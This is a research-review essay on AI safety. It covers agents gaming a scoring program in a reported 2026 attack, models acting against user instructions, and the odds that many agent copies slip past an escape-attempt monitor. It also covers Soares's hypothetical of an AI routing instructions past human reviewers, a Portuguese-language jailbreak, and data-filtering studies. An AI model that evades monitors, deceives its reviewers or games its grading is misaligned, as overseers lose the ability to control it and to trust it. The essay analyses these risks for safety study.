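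It is much less clear whether any of these goals would have outlasted the task. Some of the OpenAI agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. An agent that valued its own survival above all would not do that, though the behavior fits Gallow's point that the best means depend on the decision. The investigators could not examine the wider causes, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack.

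We would have stronger evidence of a lasting goal if a model pursued the same end across unrelated tasks, even when this made it do worse at them. Some case studies by Anthropic's alignment researchers come closer to this, describing models that acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. But we cannot tell from individual cases how common or stable such motivations are.

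Signs of concealment would not be enough to show that an agent has a long-term goal either. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded what the user had authorised and by what it did to avoid detection. An agent with a secret long-term goal would probably rate highly on both, but so could one that was only hiding its cheating on a single test.

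Wanting high scores could itself become a lasting goal if training instilled it in every task. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has a similar fear. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, according to a November 2026 Forbes Australia article on his Hinton Lectures. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

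Developers can restrain a persistent agent without knowing its goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a blocked agent could otherwise keep trying. If a monitor missed one attempt in 1,000 and only blocked the rest, an agent that made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the monitor also ended the task at the first attempt it caught, the agent could get through only on its first attempt, a 0.1 percent chance. But each copy of the agent gets a first attempt, so with 1,200 copies the chance that at least one gets through is about 70 percent, assuming the monitor's mistakes are independent.

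## Whether danger can be seen in the parts before they are combined

A monitor that blocks escape attempts can act only once an attempt has begun. Developers would rather find the danger earlier, in a model's training data or in the separate steps of its reasoning. That may not work if new abilities come from combination, because harmless parts could form a harmful whole. Hampton's volunteers, for example, imagined a vine in the living room, which was not in any list of facts about fruit or furniture. But if an ability depends on the parts that were combined, developers should be able to remove it by removing those parts.

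### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the pessimistic side in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He had met researchers at large AI companies who thought they could simply train AI systems not to deceive people. His argument against them runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system could sometimes get closer to its goals by deceiving its operators. Whether it could is a fact about the world, and training the system does not change it.
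2. A capable system is good at finding and using facts that help it.
3. It finds them with general habits of thought, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each habit is harmless, and the system needs it for ordinary work.
4. Training can teach a system to avoid thoughts that look deceptive, but it cannot remove the general habits without crippling the system.
5. The system will therefore go on combining these habits in new ways, and some combination may exploit the advantages of deception without containing a single thought that the training taught it to avoid.

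Soares is one of the few writers to link recombination and danger directly. He thinks much of intelligence consists of recombining old patterns of thought to notice new truths, so developers can't forbid such recombination.

He illustrates the argument with an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Long lists of instructions cause delays because the human operators stop to read them, and sometimes discard them. The system has no memory of the discarded lists, so it mistakes the delays for a fault that might lock up the laboratory for 200 years. Whenever it starts to think about the operators' checks, its training cuts the thought short. Another part of the system notices these interruptions and tries a method that has worked on strategy games and network routing. It redraws the problem as an abstract graph and searches for a route to the goal. The route it finds, waiting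 for a particular weekday and sending a dozen or so shorter requests first, gets the instructions past the human reviewers.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, asked why a blocked system would turn to a graph when something far more mundane would probably work. Xu also said that many researchers plan to train AI systems to report their own reasoning faithfully, which is different from penalising deception. Soares agreed that the question about the graph was fair. He expected honest reporting to run into a similar problem, because a system may learn to report honestly in training and then stop as it becomes more capable.

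The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made Xu's question more pressing. The agents' written reasoning included their plans to trick or tamper with the scoring program, so the danger was visible in the individual steps. The attack therefore does not support Soares's argument that the danger would be hidden.

His first premise has better support. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* returns to Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to stop copying themselves in his test environment. They had no thoughts to inspect, yet their behaviour misled him because his test favoured organisms that behaved differently there. Ofria eventually succeeded by watching for the specific outcome he did not want and stopping it as it began.

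Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar point with Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) whose new ways of thinking went beyond its training. In the passage Arnold quotes in *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, they compare its developers' alarms to alarms that react to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. Such alarms might work in both English and Spanish, but they would miss someone who thought about lightning in terms of electricity and air pressure.

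The story illustrates Soares's argument but isn't evidence for it. The book does mention a real and much simpler case. Companies trained models in English to refuse certain requests, and users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. Arnold takes some hope from the story, since developers could also train a model to notice when it starts to think in a new way.

### Facts that no document states

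A similar worry is that a model could work out a dangerous fact from hints scattered across its training documents, even if a developer had deleted every statement of that fact. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models can do this.

The experiments used harmless facts. In one, researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on distances between known cities and "City 50337", a made-up name for Paris. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second usually leaves two possible places, and a third normally decides between them, so no single document was enough to identify the city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, because a closer one would have made the task too easy.

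Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model which city it was, without letting it write out any reasoning. It gave the right name 56 percent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food, though the new training data had mentioned neither.

Another experiment required the models to draw on many more documents. Each document recorded one flip of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. When Treutlein and colleagues asked 24 trained models about the bias, the answers identified the right coin for 22 of them.

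GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after training on them. The inference therefore probably happened during training, which produces no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

But the models were unreliable and struggled with more complicated facts. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models could do this in cases that matter for safety. They also used only one narrow kind of document, whereas the hints in real training data would be mixed with much irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and today's models are far more capable than either, so the doubt about 2024 models is not very reassuring now.

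In later experiments, models also drew unstated conclusions about how to behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and then, when asked, described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that began to act in general as if it came from the nineteenth century after researchers trained it to give nineteenth-century names for birds. Someone checking the bird names one by one would have had little reason to expect this.

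In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that data with little effect on its own can matter once other data is added. Judging training examples in isolation can therefore underestimate what a model learns from the whole dataset.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could rebuild dangerous knowledge that a developer had removed. The filtering studies come closer.

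### Taking away the ingredients

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models on related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

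When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on the filtered documents did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer. The remaining documents presumably still contained some hints about the missing biology, but models of this size could not combine them well enough to pass the test. The result covers only one subject and one size of model, but it is some evidence against the worry in *Connecting the Dots*.

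O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back in, as anyone can with a model whose weights are public. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another safeguard.

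O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think collecting good enough data might be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than the training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing knowledge explains the resistance. They point out that safe data can still support the task a developer wanted to remove.

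The protection largely disappeared when the prompt supplied the missing facts. On a set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well if they were given a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A model with a search tool could therefore look up the missing facts, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could find them without the model's help.

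Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the idea again by removing medical text from the training data. When they removed individual words and phrases and kept the rest of each document, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

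Filtering worked better on larger models, at least up to the largest size Rathi and Radford trained. They warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Their filter also looks for text about medicine, so it may miss text on other subjects that makes a model better at medicine.

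O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about the missing biology, expecting the models' test scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Developers already filter training data, but often for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexual content before training a language model, and leaves detecting individual harms to future versions.

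### Few routes or many

Filtering training data has worked less well against toxic language than against specialised biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can find and remove those documents. A tendency to be toxic, or to go along with harmful requests, does not depend on precise facts. Deception, as Soares describes it, looks more like such a tendency, because his hypothetical system needed only general methods to deceive, and it also used them for games and routing.

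The number of different routes to a harmful result may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that a dangerous project requires five facts, and that a filter has a 50 percent chance of removing each one, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

In this case combination helps the developer, because the project fails if any of its parts is missing. Now suppose that 20 different projects would do equally well, each with five facts of its own. The chance that at least one project keeps all its facts is

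1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 47 percent

These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that filtering is most useful against abilities whose parts have few substitutes. There are probably too many ways to mislead someone for a developer to remove an ingredient from each.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises a similar worry about civilisation as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation.

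*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. It also objects to the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, germs or computer hacking, because nobody has produced a data series showing this trend. The lack of data is a good reason to doubt that a black ball is close, but it does not rule one out.

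If people invent by combining earlier inventions, the urn is misleading in one respect. Each ball they draw can combine with earlier ones to make new balls, and two white balls might make a black one. For example, 2,000 harmless inventions form about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three. If one combination in a million were dangerous, about two pairs and 1,300 groups of three would be dangerous, and inspecting the 2,000 inventions separately would reveal none of them.

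*Deep Ignorance* suggests that controlling an ingredient that many dangerous combinations need could make this less alarming. Governments control nuclear weapons this way because suitable uranium and plutonium are very hard to produce. This kind of control would no longer work in one of Bostrom's scenarios, where nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Facts are harder to control than uranium because once someone has published a fact, a capable AI system may need to find it only once, as the filtered models did in their prompts.

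### What to check

*Deep Ignorance* supports checking the parts when the danger depends on specialised knowledge. Its finding with the supplied facts also supports checking the combined result, because a model may acquire the missing parts after training. *Connecting the Dots* and the findings of Clarke and colleagues mainly support testing the finished model, because checking documents one by one can miss what a model can learn from them together. They are also a reason to examine datasets as a whole.

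If Soares's argument is right, it is a reason to check what a system's plans would do, even when each step looks innocent. This is difficult when the plan is too complicated for people to follow, and testing an open-ended system may be of little help in predicting what it will produce next year. For a black ball, checking the product could come too late, so checking the ingredients may be worthwhile even if it misses many dangerous combinations.

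Developers can combine the two checks without giving up useful knowledge altogether. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive facts out of a model and keep them in a separate database, which only trusted users could connect to the model. The company could still monitor what the model did with those facts.
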